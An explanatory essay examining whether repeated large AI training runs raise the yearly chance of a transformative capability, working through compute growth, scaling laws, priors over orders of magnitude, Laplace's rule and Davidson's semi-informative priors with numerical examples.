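# The "many rolls of the dice" argument: do repeated large training runs raise the chance of a transformative AI capability?

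## Training runs, scale and what would count as a breakthrough

The "many rolls of the dice" argument is about when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive. Companies keep training larger AI models with improved methods, and nobody knows in advance exactly what each new model will be able to do. If each model has some small chance of gaining a transformative ability, such as doing AI research without people, then training more models each year raises the chance of a breakthrough that year, much as rolling a die more often makes a six more likely. Judging the argument requires knowing what counts as a roll and what counts as a breakthrough, and neither is obvious.

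### From pretraining to a finished model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is one complete process of setting those numbers, ending in a usable model. For a language model, it starts with pretraining. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, describes pretraining as a cycle. The network takes in a piece of data and makes a prediction, then the training software compares the prediction with the actual data and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate. The cycle repeats over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

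A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text, but it often does so in bizarre ways. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. At first, the scores came mostly from human raters. Since 2024, the most productive kind of reinforcement learning has used problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics puzzles. The model writes out a chain of reasoning and is rewarded if its answer is right. According to 80,000 Hours, this stage was a tiny fraction of training in 2024 and now makes up most of it.

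*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained this model on 33 trillion tokens. The company then trained separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, using fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning for each. Finally, it trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do.

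It makes sense to count that process as one training run, since all of it aimed at one final model, but this is a choice. Olmo 3, an open family of models, raises the opposite difficulty, because one pretrained base branched into two released models, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. For the 32-billion-parameter version, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that the shared base took about 1.12 million GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip used for the training), the reasoning branch about 97,000 more, and the instruction branch about 7,000. Because the two models have over nine-tenths of their training in common, they can hardly be counted as two separate rolls of the dice.

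### Experiments and final runs

Most training inside an AI company never leads to a product. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, distinguishes the final training run, which produces the version a company releases, from the experimental "derisking runs" that prepare for it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, the generation of artificial training data, basic research, and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending.

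The Olmo 3 figures, which measure chip time, show a similar pattern. Morrison and colleagues found that 82.2% of GPU hours went to development, meaning trial settings, comparisons and failed runs. Development's share was 68.5% for pretraining and above 91% at every later stage.

An experimental run can be very small. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used language models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one GPU. DeepSeek's model has 400,000 times as many parameters. If a transformative ability needs scale, no number of such small runs will produce it directly. They can still matter, because researchers use them to find the improved methods that go into the next large run. But they are also meant to make the large run's outcome less uncertain, as the word "derisking" implies, which fits poorly with the comparison to rolling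 dice.

### Compute and effective compute

The usual measure of a run's size is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the field's standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × T

Here N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens processed. For the pretraining of DeepSeek's larger model, the formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token. Before the ordinary training calculation begins, the model has to generate its own attempts, and a reference copy of the model usually has to process them too.

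Researchers compare training runs in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the compute they use grows so fast. According to 80,000 Hours, the compute used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year since the deep learning era began. At fourfold a year, compute increases tenfold in about twenty months.

Methods improve too, so a given amount of compute achieves more than it used to. Effective compute accounts for this. Epoch AI, in a newsletter essay on software progress, defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. It measures how much compute the older methods would have needed for the same result. If a developer uses three times the compute and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold. 80,000 Hours' figures have compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold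 a year.

The efficiency half of that product is uncertain. The Epoch essay gives a best guess of about a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and attributes much of the gain to better data rather than better algorithms. The gain can also vary with scale. In one set of experiments the essay discusses, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. An improvement that looks modest in a small experiment may therefore be much larger in a large run.

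Training runs have generally grown larger, but a newer model doesn't always come from a larger run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

Some forecasters use effective compute to predict when a breakthrough will happen. An Epoch AI forecasting model, for instance, estimates how much effective compute developers will have each year, compares that with a range of guesses about how much a transformative model would need, and calculates the probability that somebody trains one that year.

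### What a scaling law predicts

During pretraining, developers track a quantity called loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. A scaling law is an observed regularity in how loss falls as models grow. The most widely used form is

L = E + a/N^α + b/T^β

where L is the loss, E is a floor that no amount of training removes, N and T are parameters and tokens as before, and researchers fit the remaining constants to data. If a developer divides its compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). Take 0.3 for both α and β, purely as an illustration. The exponent is then −0.15, so ten times the compute leaves about 71% of the removable loss, and a hundred times leaves about half.

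In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described how closely real models follow such curves over several orders of magnitude, and argued that this predictability makes investing in big models less risky. But the curves can be hard to find. Lourie, Cho and colleagues got an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each model size, but saw none when they tried only 4. Even with an accurate law, they advise caution about extrapolating, because small errors in the fit compound.

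But loss is an average over an enormous variety of text, while people's hopes and fears concern what a particular model can do. Ganguli and colleagues compare loss to seasonal averages and specific abilities to daily weather. Loss can change smoothly while individual skills vary erratically, some of them appearing quite suddenly. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) compares investing in a larger model to "buying a mystery box", because the buyer can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can't say which.

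Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. The same task could also improve predictably in one laboratory's set-up and erratically in another's. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes scaling laws for task performance as "substantially noisier and less reliable" than those for loss, but notes that accuracy often follows a simple curve under controlled conditions. 80,000 Hours is more optimistic, pointing to steady gains across many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with each tenfold increase in compute. These findings can be compatible, because pooling scores over many tasks smooths out the irregularities in each.

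For reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves as training compute increases. The share rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested how far such curves can be extrapolated. Predictions in mathematics held up well to about twice the compute used for the fit, which is a small increase for a field that plans in factors of ten. Predictions on coding and planning tasks were more variable.

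A result can be unpredictable because it is random or because it follows a rule nobody knows, so none of this yet shows that training is a game of chance. Lourie, Cho and colleagues build on earlier evidence that models with the same loss, trained on the same data, end up with the same abilities, even when nobody could have listed those abilities beforehand. To the extent that this holds, training a second model of the same size on the same data is closer to repeating the first result than to rolling the dice again.

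### Three things people call a breakthrough

The word "breakthrough" can mean a new method, a new ability in one model, or a large effect on the world. These can happen at different times, as they did with reasoning models. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning did not seem to work before 2023, because the individual steps were too unreliable for the model to reach an answer worth rewarding. The new method came in 2024, when researchers got this to work. The new ability appeared in OpenAI's o1, which scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer and others cannot. A year earlier, GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing. The effect on the world took longer. Many people still considered AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) a disappointment at the end of 2025,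 and it was early 2026 before many software engineers found them extremely useful.

The dice argument is about new abilities in single models. New methods matter because they might let the next run succeed where an earlier one of the same size failed. Most new abilities change very little, so a run succeeds only if it produces a transformative capability, one that would change the economy or the pace of research on the scale of the industrial revolution. A model could have such an ability for some time before anyone used it widely.

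The best-known candidate for a transformative capability is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Definitions vary, and 80,000 Hours uses a stricter one that requires AI to do almost all such tasks better than humans. AGI would presumably be transformative, but a narrower system might be too. For example, a system that could take over AI research would speed up later AI progress, even if it remained poor at much other office work.

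Anthropic has a threshold close to this narrower idea. It covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. In June 2026 the company judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, did not meet the threshold. The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's own researchers, especially the senior ones, and the company saw no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. In November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had now met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything observed in current ones. A developer can evidently meet such a threshold without being able to identify the training run responsible, which is a problem for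 an argument in which each run either succeeds or fails.

The argument does not concern how many times a finished model attempts a problem or how long it works on it. Users can have a model attempt the same problem 10, 100 or 1,000 times and keep the most common answer. They can also let it work for longer. OpenAI's models produced over 100 billion tokens, which 80,000 Hours equates to more than a thousand years of human thinking, on the way to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. More attempts or longer work raise the chance of solving the problem but do not change the model's parameters. A model's attempts during reinforcement learning do change its parameters, but they are part of a single training run. Developers can also train a successor on a finished model's best answers, in which case the successor's training run counts as another roll of the dice.

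## The argument, premise by premise

In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, raised a difficulty with the idea that AI will soon speed up AI research. AI has to become reliable before it can help much, but it becomes reliable through the very progress it is supposed to help with, so Patel asked why we should expect it to get that far. His guest, Carl Shulman, then an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied that "the inputs are scaling up". The reasoning Shulman then gave is the core of the dice argument, though he didn't describe it in terms of dice.

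Shulman began with the history of compute, citing *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which gives figures for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. He estimated that the data span more than 20 orders of magnitude, perhaps 24. A little over half of that growth took place between 1952 and 2010, when researchers spent similar sums on their experiments and got more compute for the money as chips improved. The rest came after 2010, at about four times the earlier pace.

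The data roughly support this. In Sevilla and colleagues' trend, training compute grew from 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010, just under ten orders of magnitude. By 2022 the largest models had reached 8 × 10²³, nearly ten more. Compute's doubling time fell from 21.3 months to 5.7, so growth rose from about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year to about 0.6.

Shulman then considered how much compute AGI might need. His low estimate was the amount of computation in a fruit fly living for a minute, which is about what the field's founders had, and with luck it might have been enough. A calculator does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of a brain's compute, because computers are fast and reliable at long chains of simple steps, but Shulman doubted that general intelligence had a shortcut like that. His high estimate was the compute needed to repeat evolution by brute force, and he found it very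 implausible that developers couldn't manage with less. Evolution produces the same fatal mutations over and over, and each generation passes on only what fits in a little DNA. Training a neural network avoids both kinds of waste.

Shulman said that in the 2000s he would have held a "pretty uniformish prior" between those extremes. A prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns before considering particular evidence. His would have spread probability across 10²⁵, 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations and the values between them. In 2005 he would also have lowered the probability of AGI in the next five or ten years, because nothing then looked close to it.

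By 2023 Shulman expected the current scale-up to cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in the next ten years or so. If people will build AGI at some point, which he thought likely, then someone who spreads their credence (degree of belief) evenly across those orders of magnitude must put about half of it on AGI arriving in that period. He called the present "a period with a very elevated chance of AI per year", and took the rapid progress of language models as further support.

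### The premises

As a chain of premises, the argument runs:

1. Some reachable amount of the inputs that are now growing, chiefly compute, is enough for AGI.
2. Nobody knows how much is enough, even to within several orders of magnitude.
3. Those inputs are growing unusually fast.
4. Therefore the yearly chance of AGI, meaning the probability that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, is unusually high.

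People who talk about dice often want a further conclusion, that a company could stumble on a transformative capability in a run from which it expected nothing of the kind. That takes two more premises:

5. Developers cannot tell in advance which run will succeed.
6. Most of the gain arrives in that one run.

The second premise is too weak to support the step to the fourth line. Someone who doesn't know how much compute is needed could still think the amount is almost certainly enormous, in which case fast growth from today's level would achieve little for a long time. Shulman reaches his conclusion by representing this uncertainty with the even prior. The first premise is also a stronger claim than it looks. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, compute might help people find the idea but cannot replace it.

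The premises about stumbling on AGI can be false even if the rest of the argument holds. Suppose AGI needs 10³⁰ FLOP and abilities improve steadily up to that point. Someone who doesn't know the figure would assign a high yearly chance of AGI now, but by 10²⁹ FLOP everybody in the field would probably see it coming. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen made this distinction in *Predicting AGI*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They tried to predict when researchers would get a clear idea of how much progress remained, and compared that moment to an aircraft taxiing to the runway rather than taking off. If that moment comes long before AGI, the fifth premise will be false by the time it matters.

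A sudden gain need not be a surprise either, since a developer might learn from small experiments that the next run will produce it. If the gain is spread over six runs, it may be impossible to predict which run will cross an agreed threshold, but a company that watched the first five would hardly have reached the capability by accident.

### One threshold or many chances

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and does not get AGI, and a second company then trains a model of the same size with the same methods. On what can be called the threshold reading, the second run has no chance, nor would any further repeats, because AGI needs some fixed amount of inputs and the first run's failure means that the amount is more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On the chance reading, each run has its own random outcome, so the second can succeed where the first failed. If every run had a 1% chance, twenty runs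 of that size would have an 18% chance of at least one success.

The two readings also give different results for large jumps in compute. On the threshold reading, a company that goes straight from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP in one run is as likely to reach the capability as a rival that covers the same range in a hundred small steps. If each run is instead a separate gamble with similar odds, the rival has had a hundred chances and the company only one.

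Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the threshold reading formally in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on problems of unknown difficulty, such as fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture and machine superintelligence. In the model, each problem has a difficulty D, and people solve it completely once they have spent D resources on it and not at all before. Cotton-Barratt conceded that this is a simplification, because resources differ in kind and luck plays a part, but thought that allowing for luck would change little.

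That seems right if the effect of luck is small compared with the uncertainty about D. Suppose the luckiest of many runs would need half the compute of a typical one. Repeating runs at a single size would then help no more than doubling the compute, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty about D spans ten orders of magnitude, that adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of success, however many runs there are.

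Dice fit the chance reading, because a six is as likely on the hundredth throw as on the first. The threshold reading is more like turning over cards one by one from a shuffled pack with one ace in it. The ace's position is already fixed, and finding it seems a matter of luck only because the players don't know where it is. Each card that isn't the ace makes the next one slightly more likely to be the ace. Turning the cards over faster finds the ace sooner, but looking at the same card again doesn't help.

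In Shulman's argument, each order of magnitude is a card, and the yearly chance rises when developers turn the cards over faster, regardless of how many training runs they do. His argument therefore doesn't support the claim that more runs mean more chances, which needs evidence of real randomness between runs. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* builds a forecasting model out of repeated trials, but even that model counts a trial only when the largest amount of compute used so far goes up by 1%, so a second run of the same size doesn't count.

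### A worked example

If ten orders of magnitude of compute remain between the largest training run so far and the most that AGI could need, and the prior is spread evenly across them, each has a 10% chance of containing the amount AGI needs. Ten is close to an updated version of Shulman's own position. At 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, a decade of growth covers six. If six was half the remaining distance in 2023, the full distance was twelve. Three years of growth have since covered nearly two, leaving about ten.

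At 0.6 orders of magnitude a year (fourfold annual growth), the first year covers 6% of the range, so the chance of AGI in that year is 6%. At 0.15 orders of magnitude a year (doubling every two years), the chance is 1.5%.

If five years pass at the fast pace without success, they will have covered three orders of magnitude, which held 30% of the probability. AGI must then lie within the remaining seven, so each now holds a seventh of the total. Another year at the fast pace has a 0.6 ÷ 7, or 8.6%, chance of success. If growth drops to 0.15 orders of magnitude per year, the chance is 2.1%.

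| Situation | Orders of magnitude left | Chance next year at 0.6 a year | Chance next year at 0.15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 6% | 1.5% |
| After five fast years without success | 7 | 8.6% | 2.1% |
| After ten fast years without success | 4 | 15% | 3.8% |

In general, with an even prior,

yearly chance = g ÷ R

where g is the number of orders of magnitude covered in the year and R is the number left at its start. The same result follows from Cotton-Barratt's formulas. If z units of resources have failed and y is the most the problem could need, one more unit succeeds with probability 1/(z × ln(y/z)). Under steady exponential growth, the number of units added each year is proportional to z, so z cancels and only the pace and the remaining distance matter.

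In the example, five years of failure raise the yearly chance by less than half, while a slowdown immediately cuts it by three-quarters. Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the practical conclusion in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He had once thought it a fallacy to concentrate so much probability on this decade, but changed his mind when he decided that he should spread the uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over years. He estimated that developers would gain more than ten orders of magnitude in the decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade in the best days of Moore's law (the long-running trend of improvement in chips), and that progress would then become slow and difficult. If the scale-up doesn't produce AGI in five to ten years, he wrote, it "might be a long way out".

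So the most likely single year for AGI can be soon even if the median date is far off. If growth in the example drops to 0.15 after five years, then as seen from the start, AGI has a 6% chance of arriving in each of the first five years and a 1.5% chance in each later year. The cumulative probability reaches 50% only after eighteen years. The argument supports the claim that the present is unusually risky or promising, which is weaker than the claim that AGI will probably come soon.

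The figures also depend on which input is growing. For the largest models alone, Sevilla and colleagues found a slower pace of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which would make the first-year chance 4%. But they had only 16 such models and thought the slowdown might be noise. Effective compute grows much faster than raw compute. Shulman told Patel that hardware efficiency was doubling about every two years, budgets about every six months, and the efficiency of algorithms in less than a year. Together those come to more than one order of magnitude a year, enough to cross the range in the example within a decade. However, if progress is measured in effective compute, the end points of the range must be too.

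### Why these end points

Davidson tried an even prior with endpoints he chose himself. The lower endpoint was 10²¹ FLOP, the computation needed to run a human brain for two weeks. He reasoned that developers would have to run an AGI for at least that long while debugging it. The upper endpoint was 10⁴¹ FLOP, a colleague's estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Each of the twenty orders of magnitude between them would get a 5% probability, but Davidson reduced this to 4% to leave a 20% chance that AGI needs more computation than evolution used. The resulting chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 was 15% if the most expensive training run by 2036 cost $100 million, and 29% if it cost $100 billion.

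The upper end of the range now matters much more than the lower end, which developers have already passed. DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain its larger model, which is ten thousand times Davidson's lower end and equal to the smallest of Shulman's three example values. Suppose the largest run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP and compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. If AGI needs at most 10³⁵ FLOP, nine orders of magnitude remain and the yearly chance is 6.7%. If the limit is 10⁴¹, fifteen remain and the chance is 4%, or 3% with Davidson's 20% set aside as well.

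No measurement would settle the upper end. It rests on a judgement that deliberate engineering must beat blind selection, and on an estimate of how much computation blind selection involved. The judgement is plausible, but the estimate could be out by several orders of magnitude, and it does not account for the chance that compute is the wrong thing to count.

That last possibility casts doubt on the first premise, but the model can account for it. In a comment on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the Global Priorities Project's repost of Cotton-Barratt's essay, a reader asked how long one should practise a Harry Potter spell before expecting it to work. Cotton-Barratt replied that the model assumes the task is possible, and that anyone who thinks this has probability p should multiply the value of working on the task by p. In the ten-order example, giving the first premise an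 80% probability lowers the first year's chance from 6% to 4.8%. After five fast years of failure, the yearly chance is 6.3% instead of 8.6%, because each failure is also slight evidence that the growing inputs are not enough.

### Why a logarithmic scale

The argument fails if credence is spread evenly over amounts of compute from 10²⁵ to 10³⁵ FLOP, instead of over their orders of magnitude. In that case, 90% of the credence lies above 10³⁴ FLOP, and the chance that AGI needs less than 10³⁰ is about one in 100,000. A decade spent crossing the first five orders of magnitude would therefore have almost no chance of reaching AGI.

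The scale is logarithmic mainly because people are unsure even of the answer's order of magnitude. Under Cotton-Barratt's rough test, one should give no more than a 30% chance to the answer lying between X and 10X, for any amount X. Someone who passes has to spread their credence over several factors of ten, and the simplest way is to spread it evenly across them.

Davidson also assumed that each doubling of compute brings a similar amount of qualitative progress. Scaling laws give this some support, since every tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion. But each cut is smaller in absolute terms than the last, and nobody knows how much further the loss must fall to reach AGI, so the laws don't establish that each order of magnitude is equally promising.

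Knowing something about how a problem works can overturn the even prior. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Doubling the spending from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of getting doses to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have done so. Cotton-Barratt described the opposite case, in which people know a slow, repetitive method that is sure to work and wonder whether there is a quicker one. Probability should then concentrate at the amount of resources the slow method requires. Repeating evolution is arguably such a method for AGI, which would move some probability from the middle of the range towards the top.

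The even prior is crude even where it is reasonable. Cotton-Barratt expected a person's real uncertainty to look more like a hump than the even prior's box. In the essay's plotted example, the box was never off by much more than a factor of two over the central range. With a factor-of-two error, the 6% in the worked example could be anything from 3% to 12%.

Fallenstein and Mennen favoured an alternative, the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. After z units of resources have been used without success, the next unit succeeds with probability α/z, where α is a constant that reflects how hard the problem is. If α is set so that the first order of magnitude again carries a 10% chance, the yearly chance at the fast pace is 6.1%, even after five years of failure. At the slow pace it is 1.6%. So the chance rises after failure in the worked example because that example assumes a fixed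 limit that developers are getting closer to. The fourth line of the argument depends on the effect of speed, which doesn't require that assumption.

### A more modest estimate

One can accept this reasoning and draw a much weaker conclusion from it than Shulman did. In an online debate about whether AGI might come from methods quite unlike today's language models, one participant saw no compelling reason to expect such a method within five or ten years. Another replied that compute had only just become cheap enough. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, very roughly the computing a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would probably cost about $30,000 five years later. Developers were also about to cross many orders of magnitude of compute while investing far more in AI. This participant thought these reasons alone did not justify putting the chance of such a method within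 ten years above about 25%, though they carried more weight when combined with the progress of language models.

A 25% chance over the decade, spread evenly, is about 2.8% a year. The ten-order example gives 60% over ten years at the fast pace, and Shulman's figure was about half. Getting 25% from an even prior at that pace, with no doubt about the first premise, would require 24 orders of magnitude still to cross. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, that range ends at 10⁵⁰, a billion times Davidson's figure for evolution. The lower number is more easily explained by doubt that the growing inputs are enough, or by an expectation that their growth will slow. Part of the difference also arises because Shulman was counting every route to AGI. Using Davidson's end points and reserving his 20%, six orders of magnitude from 10²⁶ give 30%, so 25% is close to what a cautious version of the even prior implies.

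One participant in the debate asked why the compute needed for transformative AI should be near that of a human lifetime rather than closer, on a logarithmic scale, to that of evolution. The reply was that both deserve some weight, but evolution less, because it seems "insanely inefficient". The rejoinder was that evolution also had far more data than any one life provides. Developers have already trained models with many times a lifetime's compute, so the lifetime figure cannot be a threshold for the methods they used. It still matters because it affects how much each attempt costs. If a run of that size costs $30,000 instead of $200,000, the same budget pays for nearly seven times as many attempts. But if success depends on reaching a compute threshold, the extra attempts don't help unless the methods change from one to the next.

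## The probability of success over repeated trials

The ten-order example used the threshold reading, but the dice metaphor suggests the chance reading, in which each attempt has some chance of success. The basic formula for the chance reading holds only if the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the others' chances of success.

Suppose each trial succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, N independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

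chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In its simplest form, the dice argument is that more attempts raise the chance of at least one success. With p = 2% and N = 50, that chance is 64%. Fifty trials produce one success on average, but some series produce two or three, and 36% produce none. A field that makes five such attempts a year has a 9.6% chance of succeeding that year, while one that makes ten has an 18.3% chance.

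The result can be very different if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose all fifty use the same method, and there is a 2% chance that this method can produce AGI at all. If every attempt succeeds when the method works and fails when it doesn't, fifty attempts have the same 2% chance of producing AGI as one. If the attempts instead fall into five groups of ten, and each group uses a different method with its own independent 2% chance of working, there are in effect five trials, and the chance of at least one success is 9.6%. A count of training runs is therefore of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know how much the runs have in common.

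### When nobody knows the odds

The formula also needs a value for p, and nobody has one for AGI. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the current approach cannot work, so that p is zero, and that each attempt has a 4% chance of success. The first attempt then has a 2% chance, just as before. But fifty attempts now have a 43.5% chance instead of 64%, because the chance is 87% if p is 4% and zero if p is zero. No number of attempts could raise the overall chance above 50%.

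Now suppose that all fifty fail. On the hopeful view, there was only a 13% chance of that many failures in a row, while on the other view they were certain. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the new credence in the hopeful view:

(0.5 × 0.13) ÷ (0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 1) = 11.5%

The fifty-first attempt then has a chance of just under 0.5%, and the next fifty together have a chance of 10%. So making more attempts raises the chance that at least one will succeed, but if they all fail, later attempts are less likely to succeed. Anyone who expects AGI soon because the number of attempts is growing should also account for the attempts that have already failed.

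How much past failures should lower the estimate for the next trial depends on how sure one was of the odds beforehand. Someone certain that p was 2% would still give the next attempt 2% after fifty failures. In the ten-order example, failure raised the yearly chance because it brought developers closer to a fixed limit. If the odds are unknown and there is no limit, failure can only lower the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds.

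### Laplace's rule and Davidson's repair of it

A serious forecast needs more than two possible values of p. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace allowed every value from 0 to 1 and treated them all as equally likely. Under that assumption, the chance that N trials all fail is 1/(N + 1), and the chance that N + 1 trials all fail is 1/(N + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next trial fails after N failures, which is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Its chance of success is therefore 1/(N + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession.

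Davidson began with this rule in his 2021 report on AGI timelines. Researchers founded the field of AI at a Dartmouth College conference in 1956, so if each calendar year is a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020. Under the rule, the probability of AGI is 1/66 in the next year and 20% by the end of 2036.

He did not believe that figure. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so someone who applied it in 1956, with years as trials, would have put the probability of AGI at 50% within one year and 91% within ten. With months as trials, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a forecast that ignores this is too high from the start and remains so.

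Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's fixed assumptions with four inputs that a forecaster has to choose. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the very first trial, before there is any record of failure. The number of virtual successes determines how firmly the forecaster holds to that starting figure. The other two inputs are the start date, from which failures begin to count, and the definition of a trial. If the first-trial probability is 1/k, there are v virtual successes, and n trials have failed, then

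chance of success on the next trial = 1/(k + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where k = 2 and v = 1.

A virtual success is an imaginary observation that stands in for prior knowledge. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one virtual success, the forecaster reasons as if they had already seen one success and 99 failures. A hundred real failures then halve the estimate to 1/200. With ten virtual successes, the forecaster starts from ten successes and 990 failures, and a hundred real failures lower the estimate only to 1/110. With a tenth of a virtual success, they lower it to 1/1,100. Davidson thought the estimate fell much too little with ten virtual successes and much too far with a tenth of one. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and used 1 for most of his results.

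The first-trial probability matters far more. To choose it, he looked for classes of events that AGI might belong to. One was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He listed eleven past successes of that kind, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because such a list leaves out failures, he used a conservative estimate of a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. He estimated about 1/170 from famous mathematical conjectures, since that was roughly the yearly chance that somebody would resolve an open one, and a figure below 1/130 from a third class, technologies that transform work and society. He called these arguments "fairly weak" and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

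With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(k + n + m − 1). For the sixteen years from 2020 to 2036, this gives

16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379 = 4.2%

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary of the report, gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which must be a slip. The first-trial probability is 1/300, and 4% is the result of the calculation. If the first-trial probability were 4%, or 1/25, the result would be 16/104, or 15%, but the summary's own table gives 4% for calendar-year trials.

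The 64 failures hardly affect this result, which would be 16/315, or 5.1%, without them. Someone who starts with a low estimate expects a few decades of failure, so they have little reason to revise it. Davidson concluded that the long record of failure cannot by itself justify a very low forecast. Anyone whose forecast is well under 5% must be relying on a belief they could have held in 1956, that AGI would probably take centuries. For the same reason, the start date matters little. Counting failures only from 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, with less weight on centuries of slow technological progress, lowers it to 3.1%.

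Failure matters much more if the first-trial probability is high. Davidson tried assigning an initial 20% probability to the view that AGI cannot be built, which is the p = 0 view from the earlier example. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the years of failure raise that 20% only to 23%. With 1/10, they raise it to 67%, because so many failures would be unlikely if AGI were possible and that easy to build.

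### Years, researchers or compute

Calendar years are an odd choice of trial for the dice argument because they pass at the same rate regardless of how much effort goes into AI. Davidson tried two other definitions. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. In the other, it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to train a system. He chose percentages for the same reasons that support a logarithmic scale for the even prior.

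If each 1% increase in compute counts as a trial, a tenfold increase is about 231 trials, since 1.01^231 ≈ 10. Fourfold annual growth gives about 139 trials a year. The first-trial probability must be lowered to account for the larger number of trials. If it stayed at 1/300, the model would have implied an even chance of AGI by the time compute had grown twentyfold from its 1956 level.

Davidson based the new figure for researchers on how fast research fields normally grow. The effective number of researchers in the United States rose by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so he counted a normal year of research as about four of the 1% steps. Published AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, or more than ten steps, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half normal years. The 64 years of failure become 159 normal years, the sixteen years to 2036 become 40, and the chance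 of AGI by then becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

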